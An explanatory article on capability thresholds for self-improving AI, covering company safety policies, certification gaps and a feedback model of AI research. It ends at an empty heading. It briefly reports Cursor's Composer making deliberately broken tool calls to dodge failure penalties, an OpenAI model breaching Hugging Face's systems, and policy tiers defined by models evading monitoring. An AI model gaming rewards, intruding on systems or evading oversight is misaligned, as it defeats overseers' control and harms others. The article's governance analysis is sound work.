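# Capability thresholds for self-improving AI: definition, measurement and use in safety certification

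## Self-improving systems, capability thresholds and certification

A capability threshold for self-improving AI is a stated level of AI systems' ability to help make themselves or their successors more capable, or a stated speed of progress. When the threshold is reached, the developer must strengthen its safeguards, make a new argument that its system is safe, or halt. Several leading AI companies have written such thresholds into their safety policies, and in November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declared that it had met its own. No established scheme yet certifies AI systems against such thresholds in the way that aviation authorities certify aircraft. The success of such a scheme would depend heavily on whether anyone can measure the ability in time, and on how much assurance a certificate still gives once the system has changed.

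In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines would design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) recounts that this idea stayed theoretical for over half a century. AI companies are now starting to pursue it.

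Good's argument assumes that each gain in intelligence produces a comparable gain in the ability to design the next machine. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, notes that the philosopher David Chalmers had to make the same assumption in a later, more formal version of the argument. Yampolskiy also describes a case where the assumption fails: a program that speeds up other programs runs on its own code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more.

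That case falls in the middle of the three levels into which Yampolskiy sorts software that changes itself. Self-modification alters code without improving it, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. Self-improvement tunes a program without changing its basic algorithm, and the returns soon shrink. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) can replace the algorithm itself repeatedly, and each version is better than the last at producing the next. On this view, buying more memory for a system does not count as RSI, though a system that engineered a faster kind of memory might qualify. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of RSI.

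The term "self-improvement" has since broadened to cover any case in which an AI system helps make itself or its successor more capable. It now includes at least four quite different arrangements.

### Four arrangements, one name

A modern AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The scaffold is the prompts, tools and ordinary code that let the model act on files and programs. An agent can rewrite its scaffold without changing its weights.

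*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that does this. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on coding problems, and archives it if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a standard set of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%, with the same underlying model throughout. The run also beat a comparison in which the original agent did all the rewriting, which is some evidence that the agents became better at improving their own code. But the researchers had fixed how the archive worked and how parents were chosen, and the agents could not change either.

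Later systems have scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists one that reaches 78.3% on a subset of the same benchmark with a newer model. It is less clear how far the approach can go. According to *SIA* (2026), scaffold edits mostly improve engineering details such as parsing, retries and the routing of tool calls, and rarely produce reasoning that the underlying model could not have produced without them.

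In the second arrangement, the weights themselves change while people are using the system, as with the coding company Cursor's model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights, checks the result against a set of tests and ships it. The company can release a new version as often as every five hours. The model does little of the improving itself, since people built the loop and users supply the signal. The loop can still produce behavior nobody intended. Cursor at first threw out training examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

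A more literal version of self-improvement appeared in November 2026. Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and graded answers. The model edited itself without a training run, and one edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. Its accuracy kept rising over eight consecutive sessions.

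In the third arrangement, which company thresholds mostly address, AI systems do research on their successor while people direct the work. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in September 2026. "Leading" here means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. The improvement loop involves the whole company, including its staff, its computers and its choice of what to work on, and it produces a different model rather than a single program that has rewritten itself.

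A self-improvement loop can also run with almost no human direction. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities. It attacks a target model with prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, tries many training recipes in small pilot runs, and trains the promising ones at full scale. It then replaces the target with whichever new version gained most in safety without losing too much elsewhere, and starts again. If no candidate passes, the loop stops. Across four models, ReSI cut the average success rate of one attack method not used in training from 86% to 31%. The loop improves safety rather than research ability, and its search procedure stays the same from round to round. A better target model therefore does not improve the search, so the results do not show a small-scale intelligence explosion.

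Self-improving systems can usefully be classified by what the loop changes and who checks the change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorted 1,250 papers this way. In nearly all of them, an automatic signal scores each change, while people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy. Closed loops, in which a system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review, were rare. Systems that also rewrite their own definition of "better" were the rarest and, according to the survey, the most consequential.

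People who agree on these facts still disagree about whether to call them RSI. Some AI companies count any contribution from AI to model development, while others count only full autonomy. Conitzer encountered this problem in October 2026, in a working group that FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, had convened to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. The group soon found that it had to settle what RSI meant, for example whether it includes a process that runs much faster but in which people still do some of the steps. Conitzer thinks this already seems to be happening. The group's conditions ranged from reducing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure that the resulting AI would not fill the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range mainly to members' different expectations about what would happen next. A rule that takes effect "when RSI begins"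 would face the same disagreements, which is a good reason to tie it to a narrower ability that people can test for.

### What a capability threshold is

Capability thresholds belong to rules of the form "if a system has this ability, then these safeguards must be in place before the next step". For example, a company might commit that it won't let a model capable of doing the work of a skilled AI research team work on the company's own research until it has protected the model's weights against theft by a well-funded attacker and set up monitoring of what the model does on its computers. People can agree to such a rule even if they disagree about when the ability will arrive, or whether it will, and those who doubt that it will arrive expect to have to do little to comply.

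The weak point of if-then commitments is timing. Strong security can take many months to build, so starting only when a model crosses the capability threshold can be too late. Some policies therefore add a lower, early-warning threshold that triggers the preparations.

A rule can also set several levels. *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), proposes five. Ordinary research assistance would need no extra limits, while automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal would require isolation and logs. Systems that form their own hypotheses and alter their own structure would face resource limits and compulsory outside tests. Systems that do most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audit. At the highest level, unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement (RSI) would in principle be forbidden. The scheme is sensible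 enough, but someone has to decide when a system that forms hypotheses has begun to do most of the research and therefore needs a licence.

A capability threshold is different from the evidence that a system has reached it. A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of problems that a system solves, is one kind of evidence. It creates no obligation until someone specifies what is required at which score, and it may not predict much about performance on tasks unlike those in the test. The score also depends on the code around the model, called the scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised the score of one set of weights from 20% to 50% by changing only this code, so a tester who had stopped at the first scaffold would have badly underestimated what the model could do. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a threshold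 less reliable because the test can miss that a model has reached it.

Compute thresholds are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such a threshold has advantages, because a developer can work out the number before the model exists and an outsider can roughly check it. But it is poorly suited to self-improvement, because a count of training operations would not reflect gains made in other ways. Zhang and colleagues raised their agent's score without any training, and Liu's model edited its weights using only the kind of computation that answers ordinary questions.

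A capability threshold is also not an estimate of risk. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that the danger from an autonomous system comes from the combination of what it can do, how independently it acts, what it has access to, and how weak the safeguards are. A model has the same capability on a sealed test machine as on a company's main computing cluster, but the risk is very different. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, writes that the RSI threshold "doesn't represent danger by itself". The threshold deliberately leaves out access and safeguards. Once a system reaches it, they start to matter a great deal, and somebody has to examine them.

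That examination often takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by tests, records or analysis that a critic can challenge. Below the threshold, the case can be short, because the developer can argue that the model cannot do the dangerous thing and cite the tests it failed. Once the model passes those tests, that argument no longer holds, and the developer has to show that the safeguards would hold against a system that has the ability. The location of the threshold matters because this is much harder to show.

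### What certification would need

A safety case is an argument, and a developer can write one for its own use. Certification is a formal finding by an authorized body that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. It has five elements, all of which are present in the certification of a passenger lift.

| Ingredient | A passenger lift | Frontier AI and self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A defined object | One installed lift | Unsettled: the weights, the weights with their scaffold, or the laboratory that uses them |
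| A requirement | The brake holds a stated overload | Each company words its own |
| A test | An inspector loads the lift and tries the brake | Task tests and company records, with no common pass mark |
| A body entitled to decide | A public authority, or an inspector whom it licenses | None; companies judge their own crossings |
| A period of validity | Until the next inspection or a major alteration | No common rule |

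The most obvious gap is the lack of a decision-maker. Outside scrutiny is growing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures. This would make a certifier's work possible, but it would not give anyone the authority to withhold a certificate. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit that is drafting guidance with developers, sees broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement need a new kind of oversight. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports "no consensus" on what form that oversight should take.

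Governments could create an authority by law fairly quickly if they wanted one, but the test may take longer because people are learning to measure self-improvement loops much more slowly than they are learning to build them. Chen and colleagues found that measurement good enough for governance had the fewest papers of any area in the field. Only 60 of the 1,250 papers they reviewed dealt with foundations, limits and safety together, while improvement during deployment and improvement through training each had more than 300.

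### A certificate for something that changes

Even with all five ingredients in place, a self-improving system would be hard to certify because it may keep changing. Yampolskiy pointed out that a proof of safety covers only the source code it was written for. If the code changes, the proof must be redone, though redoing it for a small change may be easier than starting afresh. Tests have the same limitation. Zheng and colleagues observe that safety training that works on one version of a model does not necessarily carry over to the next. A certificate tied to one version of Composer could be out of date the same day.

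*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) explains why freezing a self-improving system's weights and certifying those may fail. It treats a system as a pair, the frozen weights W and the changeable code C around them. The solutions the system can reach depend on both, so an agent that rewrites C may reach more solutions without changing W. If the set of reachable solutions stays fixed, improvement levels off and an old test remains informative for some time. If the set keeps growing, improvement can come in jumps. A certifier cannot tell which case applies just from knowing that the weights are frozen. Regulators of medical devices and vehicles already face a milder form of this problem with products that learn.

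The other difficulty is that the danger can arise before release. Product certification is usually required before sale, on the reasonable assumption that a product such as a lift harms nobody while it is still in the factory. But an AI system that does AI research has its main effect inside the company that builds it. The company uses it internally, perhaps for months, before any public release. During that time, the system could speed up the making of a more capable successor or act on the company's own computers in ways that nobody intended. A certificate due at launch would come after this period of internal use. An OpenAI employee said in Scribner's report that by September 2026 the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments as people directed.

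So the check has to come earlier, when a company first uses a model for its own research, or even during training. Outsiders see very little at that stage. Chen and colleagues warn that the most advanced self-improvement work is visible only through what the laboratories choose to publish. A certifier would depend on the same laboratories for access, records and prompt warning. Most thresholds that apply this early in development were set by the companies themselves.

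## How AI companies word the threshold

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, proposed in 2023 that developers publish if-then safety policies. Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with such a policy when Anthropic's was at version 2.2. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic base their self-improvement thresholds on different quantities, and each has revised its wording at least once.

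### OpenAI: an assistant for everyone, then a fivefold speed-up

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect matches that of giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". To meet this definition, a model must either be a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or, for several months, produce generational improvements, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example of this pace.

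OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the speed a lagging one, so the agent should appear before progress accelerates. The High threshold is an early warning for both. OpenAI reasons that when a model reaches High, self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and the large investments in security and safety research needed for Critical should already be well advanced.

This wording dates from version 2 (April 2025), the first to treat self-improvement as its own category. The previous version put it under "Model Autonomy", together with a model's ability to act alone for long periods and to copy itself and survive. OpenAI split them because a rapid acceleration in capabilities would be hard to track, might be irreversible and would need different tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.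 The framework requires every tracked category to be measurable, meaning OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the danger. Critics doubt that the Critical level for self-improvement meets this requirement.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets a different threshold. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It puts self-improvement under "loss of control", which has three tiers. A second-tier model has roughly the impact of an expert human on complex, sustained work and can reliably evade monitoring. A third-tier model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether it is evading human control. None of the tiers is defined by research speed, so a model that tripled the pace of OpenAI's research but was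 poor at hiding its reasoning would not fit any of them well.

OpenAI may soon change its 2025 wording. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI found signs that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. In response, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises "a broader approach" that goes beyond the current framework. Most of that framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI was still using its High level in November, when its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) included tests for High self-improvement. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the finding that Astra reached High, the first publicly released OpenAI model to do so, but its companion model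 Sol did not.

### Google DeepMind: a record of acceleration, or a whole team replaced

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has resulted in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

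The acceleration level depends on what has already happened, so a model that could speed up research enormously but had not yet been put to work would not have reached it. Google DeepMind tries to get earlier notice by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below each critical level, to catch a model that might cross that level before the next full assessment. The company may move an alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable.

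Alongside formal tests, Google DeepMind counts an unusual kind of evidence here, information about its own research progress. It does so because it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does. With weapons or hacking, an outsider may work harder than the company's own testers to get dangerous help from a model, so the tests have to allow for that. Using its own progress as evidence seems reasonable, although it means that much of the evidence consists of internal records.

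Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, released in September 2025, narrowed the definitions to pick out the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). It kept research ability and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in separate sets of levels. Version 3.1, released in April 2026, merged the two and added a lower "tracked" level for less severe risks. The tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness, not research, so Google DeepMind still has no equivalent of OpenAI's High. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the update as an improvement but criticises the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

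### Anthropic: from a junior researcher's job to the pace of progress

Anthropic has changed its threshold more often than the other companies, and it keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the log (Anthropic, 2026), version 2.1, of March 2025, split the thresholds for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could "fully automate entry-level AI research work", and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", roughly the growth in training computation once better algorithms are counted in. Anthropic made the split to clarify which abilities would require safeguards beyond those it then had.

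Within a year the lower level had become hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out "is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. By then Anthropic had promised a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on that determination.

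Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. Its threshold for AI research included the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers soon pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities advance or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, published five weeks after 3.0, specified the rate at which capabilities advance.

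Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but the threshold changed substantially for anyone who had read it the other way. Doubling every researcher's output may raise the pace of progress by much less, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish on the same number of chips. The next two versions, in April and May 2026, dealt with outside review and with chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold.

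### Roles, shares and speeds

The wordings fall into three types: equivalence to a human role, the share of work automated, and the speed of progress.

OpenAI's High level compares the model to a person in a job, as do its superhuman research agent criterion and its loss-of-control tiers. This comparison is appealing because most people in the industry have a fair idea of what a good mid-career engineer does. But OpenAI defines neither "highly performant" nor "superhuman", and a model's abilities rarely match those of any one person. A model may write code faster than any engineer and still fail to identify a pointless experiment. The baseline for High is 2024, when researchers already had some AI help, while the baseline for OpenAI's biological threshold is the tools available in 2021.

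Anthropic's entry-level threshold and Google DeepMind's automation level both measure how much of the work AI can take over. Anthropic's baseline is the job of a junior researcher, and Google DeepMind's is the work of one of its own teams. The word "fully" is difficult to apply because those jobs change as AI takes over parts of them. Once a model writes the code, the junior researcher spends the day checking it, and "entry-level work" comes to mean something harder to automate. The threshold can therefore keep rising as models improve, unless the company defines the baseline as the job on a specific date.

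OpenAI's fivefold improvement, Google DeepMind's acceleration level and Anthropic's doubling all measure speed. They come closest to the actual worry that capabilities will advance faster than people can respond. Each needs a unit of progress, but OpenAI does not define a generation, and Google DeepMind attaches no number to "substantially" and no dates to "historical rates". Anthropic's definition is the most exact because it gives both a number and a period, though somebody still has to decide how to add up progress across very different abilities.

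### One laboratory, several verdicts

The table applies each company's wording to a hypothetical laboratory where AI writes 90% of the code, progress is 1.8 times as fast as before, and people still choose every research direction. The example assumes for now that AI caused the whole speed-up.

| Wording | Baseline | Has the laboratory crossed it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Its researchers in 2024 | Probably: an AI that writes most of the code does much of an engineer's job |
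| OpenAI, Critical (research agent) | Human scientists | No sign of it, though only a test could rule it out |
| OpenAI, Critical (speed) | Progress in 2024 | No: 1.8 is far below 5 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | "Historical rates", undated | Yes, on an ordinary reading of "substantially" |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A Google research team and its cost | Depends on what "any team" means |
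| Anthropic, March 2025, lower level | An entry-level researcher's work | Possibly: junior staff seldom choose directions anyway |
| Anthropic, March 2025, upper level | Earlier rate of effective scaling | No, if "dramatic" means at least a doubling |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Progress in 2018–2024 | No if it refers to progress, quite possibly yes if it refers to productivity |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 | Progress in 2018–2024 | No, but only just |

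So the same laboratory has probably crossed OpenAI's lower threshold and Google DeepMind's acceleration level, but it is far below OpenAI's upper threshold on speed and slightly below Anthropic's threshold. A headline that it had "reached the self-improvement threshold" would be almost meaningless unless it named the company whose definition the writer had used.

None of the companies has a threshold for the share of code written by AI, so the 90% figure reveals very little about whether a threshold has been met. If coding took 40% of a project's time and AI removed nine tenths of that, the project would take 64% as long, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. If coding took only 20% of the time, the same AI would give a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

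People choose every direction at the laboratory, but that is also weak evidence that its models could not choose them, because its managers may prefer to keep that decision. Most of the thresholds refer to ability, so to check them somebody would have to let a model choose some directions and see how well it did.

The phrase "any team" makes Google DeepMind's automation level ambiguous. If it means every team, a model stays below the threshold as long as AI can't take over the work of one team. If it means at least one team, the imagined laboratory may already have crossed the threshold. For example, AI could do all the work of a group that makes training code run faster and takes its goals from people higher up, while people elsewhere in the company still chose every research direction.

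Whether the laboratory meets the threshold also depends on what the "old rate" means. If it means the 2024 rate, and progress in 2024 was 12% faster than the 2018–2024 average, then 1.8 times the old rate is slightly more than twice the average. The laboratory would then meet Anthropic's threshold with no change in its models or its work. The cause of the acceleration matters just as much, because all three companies count only acceleration due to AI. If extra chips had raised the pace by a factor of 1.2, AI would account for the remaining factor of 1.5, and the laboratory would be well short of a doubling.

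### Objections to OpenAI's Critical level

At 1.8 times the old rate, the imagined laboratory could almost triple its pace before it reached OpenAI's Critical speed, which is five times the 2024 pace, sustained for "several months". A critic writing in 2026 argued that this threshold is far too permissive. If "several months" means six, a laboratory would make thirty months of progress at that speed, or about six generations of models at four weeks each, before it met the threshold. The critic put the total at roughly three years of progress, even on the generous assumption that the pace stopped rising at five times the 2024 level, and expected it to reach ten or twenty times.

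The critic seems to be right about timing. OpenAI could reply that the speed criterion is only the lagging indicator, and that the research-agent criterion should be met first. But that criterion requires a superhuman agent, one that does research better than the best people, and a model somewhat below that level could already be speeding up its successor's development a great deal.

The critic also argued that neither indicator is measurable. OpenAI names no benchmark or method for the research agent, and for the speed it doesn't explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. The critic cited the research group Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training algorithms become more efficient, one of the better-measured trends in the field. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. Many recent gains have come from later stages of training, which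 are measured less well. The critic concluded that a fivefold acceleration lasting several months might already be hidden within the uncertainty. That is probably too strong for a sustained acceleration, since models would visibly improve by large steps every few weeks. It is more convincing for the first months, when a warning would be most useful.

The remaining objection is to a provision the critic called an escape hatch, which lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another leading developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Those conditions are substantial, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the last one. Google DeepMind has a similar provision, under which it may accept less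 security than it recommends for a model if that security at least matches what similar models have. These provisions don't change the definition of the threshold, but they make it harder to predict what would happen after a model crossed it, especially in a race, where some competitor is quite likely to have weaker safeguards.

As a replacement, the critic proposed a halt when a model's time horizon passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. The critic chose two months because a good researcher working without AI needs about that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. If the time horizon doubles every three and a half months, as the critic assumed, models would reach two months in roughly two years. The critic admitted that the figure was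 somewhat arbitrary and possibly still too permissive, but thought it better to commit to a concrete number in advance.

Nobody could settle the case of the imagined laboratory from its three facts, but the proposal would let an evaluator run a test and report a number. The critic wanted independent bodies to settle such cases, and noted that outside groups had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks while none had tested it for self-improvement. Under the proposal, however, a halt would rest on one set of tasks, and it would come late if models improved faster at real research than at those tasks.

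### The case for flexible wording

Anthropic's main argument for flexibility comes from its first year under a stricter policy. In October 2024 it reviewed its compliance and found four shortfalls. It had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, using the extra time to improve its elicitation. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of autonomy with ones it considered stronger, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques. In one area, it had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold safety buffer in scaling that the policy called for, because no available technique could predict capabilities that confidently.

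Two of those rules had worked against their own purpose. Meeting the deadline would have meant weaker elicitation, and having to keep using placeholder tasks would have meant keeping a weaker test. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance, and it extended the interval between tests to six months. It calls the policy a living document. Google DeepMind similarly warns that the science of risk assessment is still developing and that its judgments will often be partly subjective.

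Flexible wording can also lead a company to act earlier than a fixed number would. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. "Equivalent to a mid-career engineer" is vague enough that OpenAI could probably have argued that Astra fell short. Mowshowitz credited the company for "admitting this rather than dodging".

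But the same vagueness would have protected a company that did dodge. An outsider who reads that a model has not "substantially" accelerated progress can't tell whether the company measured a small effect or chose a demanding meaning of the word. Anthropic's experience also supports vague thresholds less than it first appears to. All four of its shortfalls concerned how and when to test (the deadline, the tasks, the techniques and the safety margin), and none arose because the company had defined the dangerous ability too precisely. A developer can let its testers improve their methods and still say exactly what they are testing for, as Anthropic did in version 3.1 when it specified which kind of doubling it meant.

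A better reason to keep the definition open is that nobody has yet seen AI take over AI research, so a precise threshold set today may measure the wrong thing. Anthropic based its lower level of March 2025 on a junior researcher's job, and eleven months later it could barely tell whether its latest model had reached that level. Keeping that wording would have made the threshold only seem precise. But Anthropic changed the definition just as its models were getting close to it, which is when a company has the most to gain from moving the threshold.

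## What the threshold could measure: a level, a speed or self-amplification

A threshold for self-improvement can measure how capable a model is, how fast capabilities advance at the company that uses it, or whether each gain makes the next one come faster (self-amplification). The companies' thresholds cover the first two, but none directly measures self-amplification, which is what I. J. Good had in mind when he described an intelligence explosion.

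A laboratory can rate high on one of these quantities and low on another. Suppose a laboratory doubles its stock of chips and works twice as fast from then on, but doesn't keep accelerating. A rival still works at its old pace, but each improvement in its models now makes the next one slightly easier to find. The rival's progress looks normal this year, but in a few years it could be well ahead.

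### A reproduction number for AI research

In an epidemic, the reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects. The epidemic grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar number, R, for AI research.

The system in the model is a laboratory, including its AI models, its computers and usually its human researchers. Its research capability, x, rises as the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks falls. The scale is logarithmic, so every halving of the cost adds the same amount to x. Capability then grows at this speed:

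speed = r × f(x) × e^Φ

Here r is the laboratory's baseline productivity, which depends on its staff, money and chips. The factor f(x) shrinks as x rises, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The factor e^Φ is the boost from AI, which equals 1 when AI contributes nothing and grows as AI gets better at research.

Suppose x rises by a small amount, say 0.01. Better AI could make research more productive, and the recursive gain, a, measures by how much. If a = 3, the rise could add about 3% to productivity. But some of that help never reaches the next model, because an idea fails its tests, waits for a reviewer or is left out of the training run. The share that does reach it is χ (chi), so the actual boost is χa. Meanwhile, the laboratory has used up some easy discoveries. The rate at which this makes progress harder is σ (sigma), and if σ = 2, the same rise in x lowers productivity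 by about 2%.

Research speeds up if the boost outweighs the added difficulty, that is, if χa is greater than σ. Dividing one by the other gives the reproduction number:

R = χa / σ

With a = 3, σ = 2 and χ = 0.5, the boost is 1.5% and the loss is 2%, so R = 0.75 and gains fade. If χ rises to 0.8, the boost becomes 2.4% and R = 1.2, so gains compound. This increase comes from the laboratory getting better at using an AI whose research ability has not changed, perhaps by checking AI-written experiments more quickly.

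χ can be high even when people evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions, as long as they do so efficiently. A fully autonomous system would have a low χ if its results kept failing evaluation. Conitzer's working group asked whether recursive self-improvement can happen while people still do some of the steps, and Burtsev's model implies that it can.

### Why a crossing can be invisible

The remaining quantity is the delay, τ (tau), between an improvement in AI and its return as greater research capability. The delay has no effect on whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast gains compound. When R is close to 1, a small gain grows at a rate of about

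vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

where v is the current speed of progress. The product vσ is the rate at which rising difficulty would wear a gain away if there were no feedback. Take vσ = 1 per year, which means that a one-off lead would lose almost two thirds of its size in a year, and a delay of half a year. At R = 1.2 the formula gives 0.2 / 1.6, or 0.125 a year. A laboratory that got slightly ahead of its expected path would see that lead grow by about 13% in a year and double in about five and a half years.

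At R = 0.75, the same lead would shrink by about 17% a year. Over a half-year development cycle, the lead would therefore grow by 6% for a laboratory that amplifies its gains and shrink by 9% for one that doesn't. Current measurements are far too coarse to detect this difference. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's 2026 estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

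More chips and researchers raise v, which speeds up compounding, but only up to a limit of ln(R)/τ. At R = 1.2 with a half-year delay, a lead can't grow by more than about 44% a year, however much the company spends. To exceed that, the company has to raise R or shorten the delay.

### Speed and compounding

R does not depend on the speed v. Doubling v doubles both the rate at which the laboratory uses up easy discoveries and the rate at which AI's help feeds back into research, so the balance between them stays the same. A laboratory can therefore progress fast without self-amplification. The laboratory with R = 1.2 and a lead growing by 13% a year shows that self-amplification can also occur when progress is slow.

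Burtsev simulated several cases that differ only in the recursive gain a. Capability ranges from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current research approach. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, is set at 0.5, and superintelligence at 0.8. As capability increases, χ rises from 0.5 towards 1, and σ rises from 2 without limit. The peak values of R in the table follow from these assumptions.

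| Recursive gain a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev set the 24-year baseline using expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, so the years are useful mainly for comparing rows, not as forecasts. When a = 0.5, R never gets near 1, yet AI's help still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. When a = 3, R is above 1 only from about 11% to 30% of the way along the scale and falls back below 1 well before AGI, but that brief period helps cut the time to AGI almost in half.

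The problem with using R = 1 as the threshold is that R can fall below 1 again while the models keep getting more capable. A rule that lifted safeguards when R fell would then lift them when the models were more dangerous than before. A threshold based on level of ability does not have that problem. A speed threshold is also useful, because faster progress leaves less time to build safeguards, whether the cause is a feedback loop or a very large order of chips. Self-amplification is more useful for predicting what will happen next.

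### Several laboratories at once

Laboratories also learn from one another by reading each other's papers, hiring each other's staff and using the same tools, and sometimes the same models. R can therefore be above 1 for a group of laboratories even if it is below 1 for each one alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal R of 0.7, and each gain at one also produces a gain 0.4 times as large at the other. A gain of 1 at the first laboratory then leads to gains of 0.7 there and 0.4 at the second, or 1.1 in total. After another round the total is 1.21.

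With more laboratories, Burtsev puts these numbers into a matrix and uses its spectral radius, the factor by which gains across all the laboratories eventually grow each round. In one simulation, three laboratories that were each below 1 shared improvements freely and took 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. Another three that shared less took 6.1 years, even though one started exactly at 1 and their baseline research effort was 25% higher.

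Both simulations use invented numbers, but the arithmetic is still a problem for the company policies. Each company judges only its own progress, so every company could correctly report that it was below the threshold while the industry as a whole was above it.

### The same condition in economic terms

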